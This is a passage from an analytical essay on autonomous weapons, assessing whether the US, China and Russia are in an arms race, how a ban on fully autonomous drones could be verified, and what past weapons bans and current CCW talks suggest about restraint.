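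The same institute estimates that Russian military spending rose by 38% in 2024, which easily passes the test for growth. But Russia was fighting a large war, and Wallace's definition concerns rivals arming against each other. Russia's drone purchases are much better evidence about the fighting in Ukraine than about its view of American autonomy programmes.

As of December 2026, the three countries do not meet Wallace's definition of an arms race. Only the United States and Russia show signs of abnormal growth, for different reasons. The assessment of the United States could change if Congress provides the $350 billion, but a race with China would still require China to speed up.

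Measured separately from total spending, drone budgets are growing at several times Wallace's threshold, which is the best evidence for a race. American requests for drones and counter-drone weapons rose by a factor of 4.5 in one year. But spending on new categories of equipment often grows quickly from a small base, and a government can pay for them by cutting something else, as Michael proposed. The full $74.6 billion would be 5% of the request. The $6.2 billion in the Senate bill is about 0.6% of its total, close to the share that Scharre thought too small to count, although he was measuring AI research, not drones.

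### Is AI still too general to race in?

Scharre's second argument is weaker for autonomous weapons than for AI as a whole, because drones with warheads are plainly weapons and two countries can race to build more of them. Hegseth's talk of millions of drones focuses on the number of weapons, as the naval race between Britain and Germany did around 1910.

The argument still applies to the computers inside the drones, though. Those in Russia's V2U drones are commercial products, and similar hardware runs civilian robots, so counting AI chips doesn't show how many are in weapons. Governments can see each other racing to build more drones, but they have to guess whether there is also a race in autonomy.

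The spending test can miss a race to build autonomous weapons. Writing software that lets a drone attack without approval might cost, for illustration, a few tens of millions of dollars. If the United States and China each doubled spending on such a programme every year for five years, they would be racing in any ordinary sense, but the increase would barely show in military budgets of hundreds of billions. Wallace designed his test for battleships and missiles, which are expensive. When it finds no arms race, that is good evidence against a ruinous spending contest, but very weak evidence that governments are holding back on autonomy.

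### Following the rival or the last war

Governments buying because of rivalry should adjust their purchases to what their rivals buy, whereas governments applying the lessons of recent wars would buy much the same things even if their rivals bought nothing new. These motives are hard to separate, because armies study foreign wars to prepare for wars they may have to fight.

American officials now talk mainly about the wars, whereas three years earlier Replicator's sponsors had talked mainly about China. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon needed to learn from how Ukraine used drones against drones cheaply and at scale. Hegseth also used Ukraine to justify the new command, though he thought the lesson was the need to adapt quickly rather than the superiority of any one drone.

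The senators behind the 2027 bill cited "increasingly aligned adversaries", naming China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and complained that the armed forces were slow to apply the lessons of modern battlefields. American operations in 2026 had also shown how low the country's munitions stocks were.

The Pentagon seems to have learned what to buy from recent wars, but China is probably the main reason its $53.6 billion request is so large. More than a quarter of the money is for counter-drone weapons, which answer a threat that American forces have already met in the Middle East. The request also covers contested logistics, which means supplying forces while under attack. That would matter most in a long war far from home, which sounds more like a war in the Pacific.

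Some evidence suggests that China has also reacted to the United States. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) found that Chinese strategists had closely studied American plans for military AI and that these plans had influenced their own thinking. But Xi's call for unmanned and intelligent forces came before Replicator, and there is no public evidence that China bought more drones because of Replicator.

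Domestic interests also help to explain American purchases, and Wallace's definition of an arms race excludes growth that comes from them. The Pentagon designed its request around a one-time chance to pass a party-line bill. Hegseth has appointed two technology executives, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Palmer Luckey of the drone maker Anduril, to help direct a project on the future of warfare. Companies like theirs would benefit if people believed there was a race, even if there wasn't one.

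A government's reason for buying drones matters most to the pessimists' argument when a war ends or a rival offers a deal. A government that buys them because of China might accept limits if China did too, but one that buys them because they worked in Ukraine would have less reason to, because it would expect to need them against other enemies as well.

### Forecasts

Kempkey and colleagues considered Scharre's objection in 2026 and still concluded that arms-race dynamics are "likely to intensify". They regard it as close to certain that smaller wars advance military AI, citing a Ukrainian system that scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. They consider it plausible but uncertain that this progress then feeds competition between great powers and makes a war between them more likely, and they say the effect may be modest.

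They give three reasons why an arms race might lead to war. Leaders who believe that AI favours the attacker may be tempted to strike first. Faster weapons leave people less time to calm a crisis. And past arms races coincided with war most often when the countries were established rivals, as the United States and China are.

They also take three counterarguments seriously. Cheap drones have inflicted very heavy losses on massed armoured attacks in Ukraine, which suggests that the technology may favour defence. Arms races do not reliably lead to war. Much of the current investment may be ordinary modernisation that several countries happen to be carrying out at once.

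They use "likely" to mean a probability of roughly 55–75%, following a British intelligence scale, but they warn that their judgements are about the direction of a change, not its size. They also don't define intensifying, so a 10% rise in drone spending and a tenfold rise would both count. Judging by the budget figures, a modest intensification is already under way in the United States. The forecast is therefore probably right, but it is too vague to show whether fully autonomous weapons will follow.

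Numerical forecasts about these weapons are scarce, and a number means little without an exact question. The answer to "Will the great powers have killer robots by 2030?" depends mostly on how the forecaster defines "killer robots". A better question, which forecasters could score, is whether the United States, China or Russia will acknowledge before 2031 that its forces attacked people with a weapon that selected them without human confirmation. But undisclosed use of such a weapon would count as a no, and outsiders might have no way to find out about it.

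## Whether rivals could verify a ban

A strike by a fully autonomous drone looks much like a strike by a remotely piloted one, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a state was keeping to a ban. The pessimists' third premise is that states cannot verify compliance at all. This is nearly true for a ban on owning fully autonomous weapons, but less true for a ban on using them.

### Same drone, different software

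A ban on all armed drones would be fairly easy to check, because inspectors can see bomb bays, machine guns and missile mountings under the wings. But Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that around 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up any time soon. A realistic ban would allow remotely controlled drones and forbid only those that choose their own targets, and the two may be physically identical.

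A semi-autonomous drone may already find, track and rank targets, then wait for a "go" signal, as Gubrud and Altmann (2013) explained in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of experts critical of autonomous weapons. Removing the wait could be as simple as throwing a switch in the software, and they concluded that it is virtually impossible to prove that no such switch exists. Armed forces are very unlikely to let a rival read their code, and Altmann adds that a state could pass an inspection and load a different version soon afterwards. He quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

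A rival trying to verify a ban would get far less access to a weapon than its buyer, and even buyers struggle to check what they have bought. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) reports that African governments rely on suppliers' claims about how AI-enabled weapons identify targets and when they hold fire.

Limits on missiles were easier to verify than a ban on fully autonomous weapons would be. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished two Soviet missiles, one banned and one permitted, that looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Any trained expert could repeat the measurement. Researchers are trying to interpret how AI models work internally, but they have no method whose results experts everywhere would accept. Fujimoto and Benz think biological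 weapons are a closer parallel. The ban on those weapons still has no formal inspection system, partly because the same equipment is used in ordinary research.

Testing would be the one real obstacle for a cheating state. Gubrud and Altmann expect powerful autonomous weapons to need long trials in fully autonomous mode, which a state could not easily hide. They argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that national intelligence services should discover any programme large enough to be a serious strategic threat. Their argument is more convincing for a swarm that hunts warships than for a small attack drone. Satellite photographs of a trial cannot show whether the operator was approving targets or just watching. A country at war can also test its software in combat.

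### What a spot check would find

Suppose a state has 100,000 drones and has secretly altered 1% of them to attack without approval. Inspectors choose 100 at random and always recognise the altered software. Each drone they choose has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 100 are clean is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The inspectors therefore have about a 63% chance of finding at least one altered drone. This result hardly depends on the size of the fleet, but it does depend on the share of drones altered, the number inspected, random selection and the inspectors' ability to recognise the altered software.

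| Share of fleet altered | Drones checked | Chance of recognising altered software | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100% | 63% |
| 1% | 300 | 100% | 95% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| None until war begins | Any number | 100% | 0% |

One per cent of this fleet is 1,000 drones, about five times as many as China showed in its televised swarm test. It is partly a political question whether a 63% chance of detecting a violation of that size is good enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt the government would accept, and neither came from a technical expert, as Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative*.

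Inspecting more drones will not solve the problem in the last row of the table. If a state keeps the software on a server until war breaks out, its drones will pass every inspection.

### Inspections that give away secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why states so rarely limit their arms, is incomplete, because a state can prove its good behaviour by letting inspectors in. In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches. For a deal to work, inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, but their access must not reveal so much that the watching state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal.

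Suppose, with invented numbers, that the inspecting state needs a 60% chance of detecting cheating. A deal is possible if the other state can safely allow enough access for a 70% chance, but not if it can safely allow only enough for 40%, even if it has no intention of cheating. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat and however little they trusted each other.

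In Iraq before the 2003 war, for example, inspectors looking for banned weapons wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that hid his weapons programmes. But he lived in the palaces, the same office protected him, and the CIA had already infiltrated earlier inspection teams. He obstructed the inspectors even though he no longer had the weapons, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had them.

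Targeting software is close to the worst case for verification. To confirm that a drone waits for approval, inspectors would want to see its code, its trained recognition model and the sensors that supply the data. An enemy could learn from the same material what the drone mistakes for a tank, how to disguise a real one, and perhaps how to jam or hack the drone. Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between openness and security to be sharpest for things that are small, quick to produce, hard to tell from permitted items and located on military bases, and software on a military drone meets all four conditions.

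Another problem is that their model assumes enough access can make detection certain. Inspectors free to go anywhere at any time would eventually find a hidden missile, but they cannot find a program that nobody has loaded yet, so even a government willing to reveal everything could not prove what software its drones would run in a war.

American and Soviet negotiators eased a similar conflict between verification and secrecy in the 1980s. They agreed on a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether each departing missile was of the banned type but revealed nothing about the design of permitted missiles. An equivalent for drones would report only whether a weapon can attack without approval. It would have to stay on the drone permanently, because a single reading would be out of date after the next software upload.

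### Proving afterwards that a human gave the order

Gubrud and Altmann would check what a drone did instead of what it could do. Their proposed treaty requires a human to order each attack, and armed forces would keep evidence of the order. With the details that Altmann added later, the scheme works as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
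2. Software converts this record into a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A "glass box", a recorder whose design is public, stores the hash with the time of the order. A second box on the drone logs when the weapon fired and receives the station's code, which shows that the two were in contact.
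4. An international body collects the hashes during routine inspections, while the state keeps the records.
5. Months later, when the information no longer helps an enemy, the body asks for the record of a particular attack and checks it against the hash.

This largely avoids the problem of exposed secrets, because a spy who stole every hash would learn nothing useful about the weapons. The scheme would catch a state that edited its records after a disputed attack. The international body could check attacks at random or follow up suspicious signs, such as reactions too fast for a person or a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could plausibly control. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks.

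The scheme has serious gaps. A hash proves that nobody has changed a record, but not that the record was accurate when it was made. A drone that the state never registered would have no glass box. An operator who approved a target every three seconds would leave a complete set of valid records, although the time stamps would show how fast the approvals came.

Jamming is a bigger problem. The scheme needs a working link between the station and the drone, and armies most want autonomy where that link fails. Jamming after an operator had chosen the target would leave gaps in an honest army's records, so a dishonest army could blame jamming for gaps in its own. Many attack drones also destroy themselves when they hit, so Altmann would have them send their data to the station before the attack. This also requires a link, and he accepts that the rules for these drones still need work.

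The evidence also arrives late, perhaps a year after the attack. The prospect of exposure may restrain a government that cares about its reputation, but it does little to reassure one that fears losing a war in the first week. Gubrud and Altmann partly concede this. They consider their measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people and at targets without strategic importance, but think stronger ones may be needed for weapons of strategic concern, which are likely to worry great powers most.

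### Limits on what inspectors can see

States could instead limit features that an inspector or a satellite can see, and accept that some permitted drones might be capable of full autonomy. European arms control offers a model. Governments gave each other photographs of each type of major weapon and, for tanks, the weight and the calibre of the main gun. Altmann would add the size of remotely controlled weapons to this information.

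| Limit on | What inspectors could catch | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Size or range | Large drones able to reach distant cities and bases | Small drones that someone carries close to the target |
| Numbers | Large aircraft beyond the agreed total | Cheap drones from small workshops, and civilian drones with explosives attached |
| Type of target | A camera on a weapon that its owner declared could find only radars | Autonomous attacks by any permitted camera drone, since remote pilots need cameras too |

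None of these limits applies to autonomy itself, but they would reduce the damage a cheat could do. That helps because, in Coe and Vaynman's model, a state needs less monitoring when its rival would gain less from cheating. However, limits on size and numbers would also restrict remotely piloted drones, which armies have come to depend on.

Civilian technology makes the number of weapons especially hard to limit. Between the world wars, governments refused to limit military aircraft, partly because factories could switch from making airliners to making bombers. Coe and Vaynman observe that the powers could have made limits on mechanised forces easier to check by also banning civilian motor vehicles, at a huge cost to their economies. A ban on civilian drones would be less drastic, but farmers, surveyors and film crews would have to give them up.

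### Rules on use and smaller steps

Rivals could also allow possession of autonomous weapons but restrict their use. Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons systems defy rigid attempts at arms control* reports Scharre's suggestion that these weapons might be acceptable within limits on geography, time and targets. For example, two governments could agree to use them only at sea, or never against people.

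Evidence that an army had broken a rule on use would come from witnesses, wreckage and captured weapons, so enforcing the rule would not require inspecting drones in peacetime. An army trying to hide violations would encrypt its drones' computers or program them to erase themselves. Russia had not encrypted the computers in the drones it used in the Zaporizhzhia strike. That strike also showed that the rule would need a much clearer definition of selecting a target.

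A rule on use suits governments that want to keep an autonomous mode in reserve. If both sides have the software ready, whoever breaks the rule first gains an advantage only until the other side turns on its own software. That makes cheating less tempting, unless the first few hours decide the war. Gubrud and Altmann also point out that states regularly respect some weapons bans that have no inspection system, such as the ban on blinding lasers.

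Confidence-building measures are more modest. Fujimoto and Benz explain that these aim to reduce risk through openness and cooperation, without agreed limits. States could invite observers to exercises, share safe methods for testing AI weapons, or keep a line open for reporting accidents. Altmann suggests that states could also test sealed records before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. A government falsely accused of an autonomous attack could then use them to clear itself.

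These measures would catch few cheats, because a host can choose which drones to show visitors. They would be more useful against errors, such as mistaking a rival's supervised drone for a fully autonomous one. In a trust dilemma, preventing that error could be enough to stop both sides from arming.

### Why computing power is easier to count

Limits on advanced AI in general would be easier to check than a ban on autonomous weapons, because developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that computing power is measurable and that few companies have much of it, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. *Summary* (2026), by the AI safety institute MIRI, proposes that inspectors visit data centres to count the chips and look for tampering.

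In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They rated the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after the same five years.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how reliable verification would have to be if two rivals agreed to pause the development of advanced AI. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country. A secret breakout is worth 3.2 if the rival does not discover it in time, but only 1 if the rival does, because both then race. If *q* is the chance of discovery, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average. This falls to 2.5 when *q* is about 32%, so inspectors could deter cheating even if they missed two attempts out of three.

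Gan chose these values for illustration, but the reasoning also applies to drones. With the same values, inspectors would need to check only about 40 drones from the fleet in which 1% are altered, if they could recognise the altered software. If the state loads the software only in war, the chance of discovery is zero. Then only a government that preferred mutual restraint to arming alone would keep the agreement, and its rivals could not confirm this preference.

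A ban on autonomous weapons could also leave rivals less time to respond to cheating than the pause in Gan's example. At the start of that pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme would need only 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 if it began after two. Inspectors have to monitor more closely to catch it in time, and after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. By contrast, an army that already had the software for autonomous weapons could convert its drones as fast as it could install it, which might take days or even hours.

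Counting chips could expose a country's secrets. Gan includes the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out this exposure, which is the main obstacle in Coe and Vaynman's account. Daley warns that monitors in a data centre could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Better analysis tools would let them infer more from the same records. The inspected country might then release less data, which would lead its rival to demand more access.

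Limits on computing power would also do little to stop autonomous weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting computing power only for military AI, based on the untested hypothesis that it predicts danger better there than in AI generally. Russia's drones in Ukraine are evidence against that hypothesis, because they run on small commercial computers and could keep flying even if a treaty halted training in every large data centre.

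## What past weapons bans show about restraint between rivals

Rivals have often limited weapons without being able to inspect each other thoroughly, and some kept to the limits even in wartime. This is the best historical evidence against the view that distrust makes fully autonomous weapons inevitable. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed attempts at restraint from ancient India to the present and found that states usually compete without limits, but that the exceptions include some very dangerous weapons.

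| What states limited | Military value | Could rivals check? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of poison gas (1925) | Low against troops with masks | Use was obvious, stocks were not | Very little battlefield use in the Second World War |
| Possession of biological weapons (1972) | Doubtful, because the effects are slow and hard to control | No inspection system | Most states complied, but the Soviet Union ran a secret programme |
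| Use and transfer of blinding lasers (1995) | Some, but other lasers do a similar job | No inspection system | No known use in war |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Useful for defending a border | Members report on their stocks | Millions destroyed, but the largest powers never joined |
| US and Soviet missiles (from 1972) | Very high | Largely, by satellite and later by inspectors | Worked for decades, but no treaty remains in force |
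| Submarine attacks on merchant ships (1930, 1936) | Very high | Sinkings were hard to hide | Collapsed early in the Second World War |

### Gas and germs

In 1899 European governments agreed not to use projectiles that spread poison gas. In April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines, where it killed or injured about 6,000 soldiers. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that it had not used projectiles. The Germans had feared that France would use gas first. Scharre and Lamberth think false American newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have strengthened this fear and so helped to start gas warfare.

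Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1% of the dead, and had little effect on the outcome. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited its use but let states keep stocks, and many governments reserved the right to use gas if attacked with it. In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. They hardly used any in battle, even while bombing enemy cities. Japan used gas against China, which had none. Germany used gas to murder people in its camps, but never against a country that could retaliate.

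This restraint depended very little on trust. Each side knew from experience that gas would not win the war and that the enemy would retaliate with its own. "No gas" was also a simple limit. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that it avoided the endless questions "some gas" would have raised about how much, where and against whom. Leaders could also keep the gas in central stores, where no junior officer could start using it.

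This history suggests that a government might keep an autonomous mode in reserve for years without using it. But a drone unit at the front may be able to switch on the software itself, so central control would be weaker. Armies also had to use gas to learn that it gave them little advantage, and they do not yet know how much they would gain from drones that choose their own targets.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further than the Geneva Protocol by banning states from making or keeping the weapons. The Soviet Union joined while it was building a large secret programme, which continued into the 1990s. Scharre and Lamberth still rank the convention among the most successful bans, because most members complied. The Soviet case shows that without inspectors, a major treaty violation can go undetected for two decades. The cheating did limited damage, partly because germs are poor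 battlefield weapons, but secret targeting software could be useful on the first day of a war.

### Limits on weapons that states valued

The missile treaties show that states sometimes give up weapons they want. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences and froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. In 1987 they banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and in 1991 they agreed to cut their long-range arsenals.

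The rules were complicated, but they applied in peacetime and only two governments had to accept them. The negotiators also chose limits that each side could check. The 1987 treaty covered missiles of a certain range whatever warhead they carried, because range is easier to verify than the contents of a warhead. Both countries kept more than enough weapons to deter an attack, so neither would have been defenceless if the other had cheated.

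The treaties weakened when countries outside them became a concern. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002, citing North Korea and Iran. The 1987 treaty ended in 2019 after Russia had violated it and both countries had complained that it did not bind China. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported "handshake deal" to avoid drastic steps for six months. In late September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that in November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains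 Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but that agreement does not limit any weapon.

The landmine treaty shows that countries can ban a weapon without the great powers, since the United States, Russia and China never joined it. When members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discussed a ban in 1995, only 14 states supported it, and the convention's consensus rule allowed any one member to block it. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and 122 of them signed a ban in Ottawa in December 1997. States have since removed or destroyed more than 53 million anti-personnel mines.

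The ban held up well while most members did not expect to need mines. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty, citing security concerns related to the war; all five had left by 20 February 2026, according to SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty until the war ends, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

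The withdrawals support the pessimists, who expect distrust to undo treaties. The five countries left because they feared a neighbour that had never accepted the ban.

### A rule that submarines could not obey

Under the old law of naval warfare, a warship had to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and make sure the crew was safe. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main advantage, concealment, and even a merchant ship could then ram it. It also had no room for the merchant ship's crew.

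German submarines mostly followed the rules at the start of the First World War. But Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, and by 1917 Germany was sinking ships without warning. After the war Britain proposed banning submarines. France and others refused, so governments restated the old rules in treaties of 1930 and 1936. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his submarines to obey them. Within weeks Germany had allowed several exceptions, including one for ships that used their radios when stopped. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

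The rules against sinking merchant ships without warning failed because following them made submarines nearly useless against those ships. Better verification would not have saved the rules, because both sides knew when a submarine had broken them.

A rule that a human must choose every target could fail in the same way for deep strikes on moving targets, because it might make those strikes impossible.

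### How autonomous weapons score

Scharre and Lamberth attribute the success or failure of past limits on weapons to how much states wanted them and whether they could work. States want a limit when a weapon seems horrible relative to its military value, and military value counts most. A limit can work when it is clear, armies can obey it in wartime, states can tell whether their rivals comply, and few states have to agree. Fear of retaliation then helps keep it in place. Whether an agreement was legally binding seems to have made little difference.

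The scores below apply these conditions to a ban on all fully autonomous weapons.

| Condition | Fully autonomous weapons | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Modest value near the front, high in deep strikes and air defence | Poor |
| Seen as especially horrible | Many people object to the machine's role, but the wounds are ordinary | Mixed |
| Clear line | Governments disagree about the definition | Poor |
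| Armies can obey it in war | Yes with a working link, often not without one | Mixed |
| Rivals can check | The forbidden part is software | Poor |
| Few states needed | Around 40 countries already have armed drones | Poor |
| Fear of retaliation | A rival with the software ready could reply quickly | Good |

Scharre and Lamberth think that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, but that states might limit particular uses. Similarly, governments agreed to limit poison gas a century ago, though none would have given up industrial chemistry.

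The scores for military value and the clear line are the most likely to change. A few disastrous mistakes might convince commanders that the weapons are less useful than they had hoped, and states could agree on a narrower definition. The number of countries with armed drones seems less likely to fall.

### The dispute over blinding lasers

Campaigners point to blinding lasers, which states banned before anyone had used them in war. In the early 1990s both the United States and China were developing lasers to damage eyesight. The Red Cross warned that these would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and would soon reach terrorists and criminals. In 1995 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a ban on using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently.

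Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* explains why countries with advanced armed forces agreed to ban blinding lasers. Experts had told them that their lead in the technology would last 20 or 30 years at most, so they would be better off if nobody had the weapons. The ban also didn't cover other military lasers, such as those that measure distances or guide bombs. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would be cheap and likely to spread in the same way, and that a ban could also exempt remotely controlled drones and self-driving cars.

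In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, law professor Rebecca Crootof (2015) argues against treating the laser ban as a model for autonomous weapons. She combined her own study of weapons bans with another scholar's and listed twelve features that make a ban more likely to succeed. They include a weapon that works badly, an alternative that does a similar job, a narrow ban and violations that others can identify. In her view, only one of them, public campaigning, favours a ban on autonomous weapons.

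Blinding lasers had many of these features. Governments knew exactly what they were giving up, and it was very little, since armies could still use "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily, and could still kill with lasers. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* notes the odd result that a laser may burn a soldier to death but may not be designed to blind one.

States would give up more by banning autonomous weapons, which are also harder to define. Crootof thinks these weapons are uniquely effective where people could not survive or react fast enough. In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015), she wrote that nobody had yet offered a coherent definition of autonomy in weapons for the laws of war. She considers submarines and crossbows closer precedents. A Church council banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1139, but they were widely used by the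 end of the century.

Human Rights Watch accepts that autonomous weapons, unlike blinding lasers, could transform war, but says this makes a ban more urgent. That doesn't answer Crootof, because a ban can be urgent and still unlikely. Sauer (2016), who supports a ban, also concedes in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* that the laser comparison "carries only so far" because autonomy is more useful to armed forces and has far more civilian uses.

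Crootof probably underrates the alternatives to fully autonomous weapons, though. Drones that attack a target a human has marked now provide most of the measured gain near the front in Ukraine, and they could replace fully autonomous weapons much as dazzlers could replace blinding lasers. But the campaigners' comparison with the laser ban has become weaker since 2015, because that ban came before the weapons were in use, and Russia has probably already used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

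Compliance with the ban on blinding lasers may not be perfect either. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American news site, reported that a Chinese military publication had described China's blinding lasers, and quoted a US official worried about compliance. But the treaty does not prohibit owning such lasers, so the report does not show that China broke it.

### Would a ban on attacking people last longer?

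Sauer suggested that governments might settle for less than a full ban and allow autonomous weapons only against equipment. But Scharre and Lamberth's main historical finding is that complete bans usually last longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others.

Scharre and Lamberth's clearest example of failed restraint is the bombing of cities. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both tried to avoid deliberate attacks on each other's civilians. On 24 August 1940 several German bombers got lost at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler promised to destroy British cities, and soon both sides were bombing civilians on purpose. Scharre and Lamberth are just as negative about the rules in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on where armies may lay mines, which many countries ignored.

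Legal writers disagree about what to learn from past weapons bans. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) uses the CCW's mine rules, as revised in 1996, as its model rather than the Ottawa ban. *Killer Instinct*, an article in the Texas Law Review, argues that a disarmament treaty would be better because it would avoid the weaknesses of the laws of war.

States could, however, write a ban on attacking people as a complete ban on one class of weapon, as they did with mines, rather than as a complicated rule about circumstances. Members of the Ottawa treaty promise never to use anti-personnel mines, but the treaty's definition excludes mines designed to be set off only by vehicles. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon includes mines. By that definition, about 160 countries already accept a ban on one kind of autonomous weapon that attacks people, while keeping a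 similar kind for use against vehicles.

A ban only on machines that choose to kill people would meet several of Scharre and Lamberth's conditions better than a full ban on autonomous weapons. Armies would give up less, because an operator usually has time to decide whether to attack a soldier on foot, and they could keep their automatic defences against missiles and drones. The rule "no machine may choose to kill a person" is also nearly as simple as "no gas".

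The rule is no longer simple when people are inside or beside the target, as a crew is inside a tank. The drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike was probably targeting propane tanks, but it killed three people. If the rule permits such attacks, it protects far fewer people than it seems to, but forbidding them would rule out most of the targets armies want to attack.

Violations would also be harder to recognise. Soldiers knew at once when the enemy had used gas, but soldiers attacked by a drone would often be unable to tell whether it had chosen its own target. One side could mistakenly believe that the other had broken the rule and retaliate, as Britain did after the bombs fell on London. Altmann's sealed records might prevent some of these mistakes, but only if governments published them quickly.

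A ban on fully autonomous weapons that attack people fits the historical record better than a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. It would probably work best between powers that both had the software and feared retaliation, as with gas in the Second World War. It would be hardest to maintain on a front like Ukraine's, where jamming is heavy and nearly everyone in the kill zone is a soldier.

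## What the great powers have accepted and refused in talks

Governments have not begun to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous weapons, not even a narrow one that would protect only people. In November 2026 the members of the CCW met in Geneva to decide whether to start. Most wanted to, but the United States and Russia did not. The conference gave experts two more years to draft a text that may not be legally binding.

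### How one country can stop the talks

The CCW, adopted in 1980, is a general treaty whose 128 members can add protocols on particular kinds of weapon. A protocol binds only the countries that join it. As of May 2026, 111 had joined the one on blinding lasers, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The newest protocol, from 2003, covers explosives left behind after a war.

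Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, even if nearly all the others support it. If each of the 128 members were 99% likely to accept a text and decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 28% (0.99^128). Real governments watch and pressure each other, so the true odds differ.

A great power can use this veto to block the agenda, the start of negotiations or the finished text. It can also let a protocol through and then decline to join it. The experts who draft texts between conferences work under a similar rule, given at the top of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), that no part of a text has reached consensus until every part has. A government can therefore accept a paragraph in March and delete it in September.

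### From the first meeting to the September text

CCW members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and a formal group of government experts took over the work in 2017. In December 2021 American diplomats rejected a binding agreement and proposed a voluntary "code of conduct" instead, according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). Two years later, members gave the experts until the end of 2026 to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", a phrase quoted in the Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. An "instrument" can be anything from a treaty to a list of guidelines, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same document.

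The great powers were sometimes on the same side. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, China, Russia and the United States all wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the term for autonomous weapons, as did India, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine. Many other delegations thought the word unnecessary, because the laws of war do not distinguish weapons by whether they kill, and because autonomous weapons can also destroy objects. Keeping it could make it easier to argue that a drone built to destroy equipment falls outside the rules.

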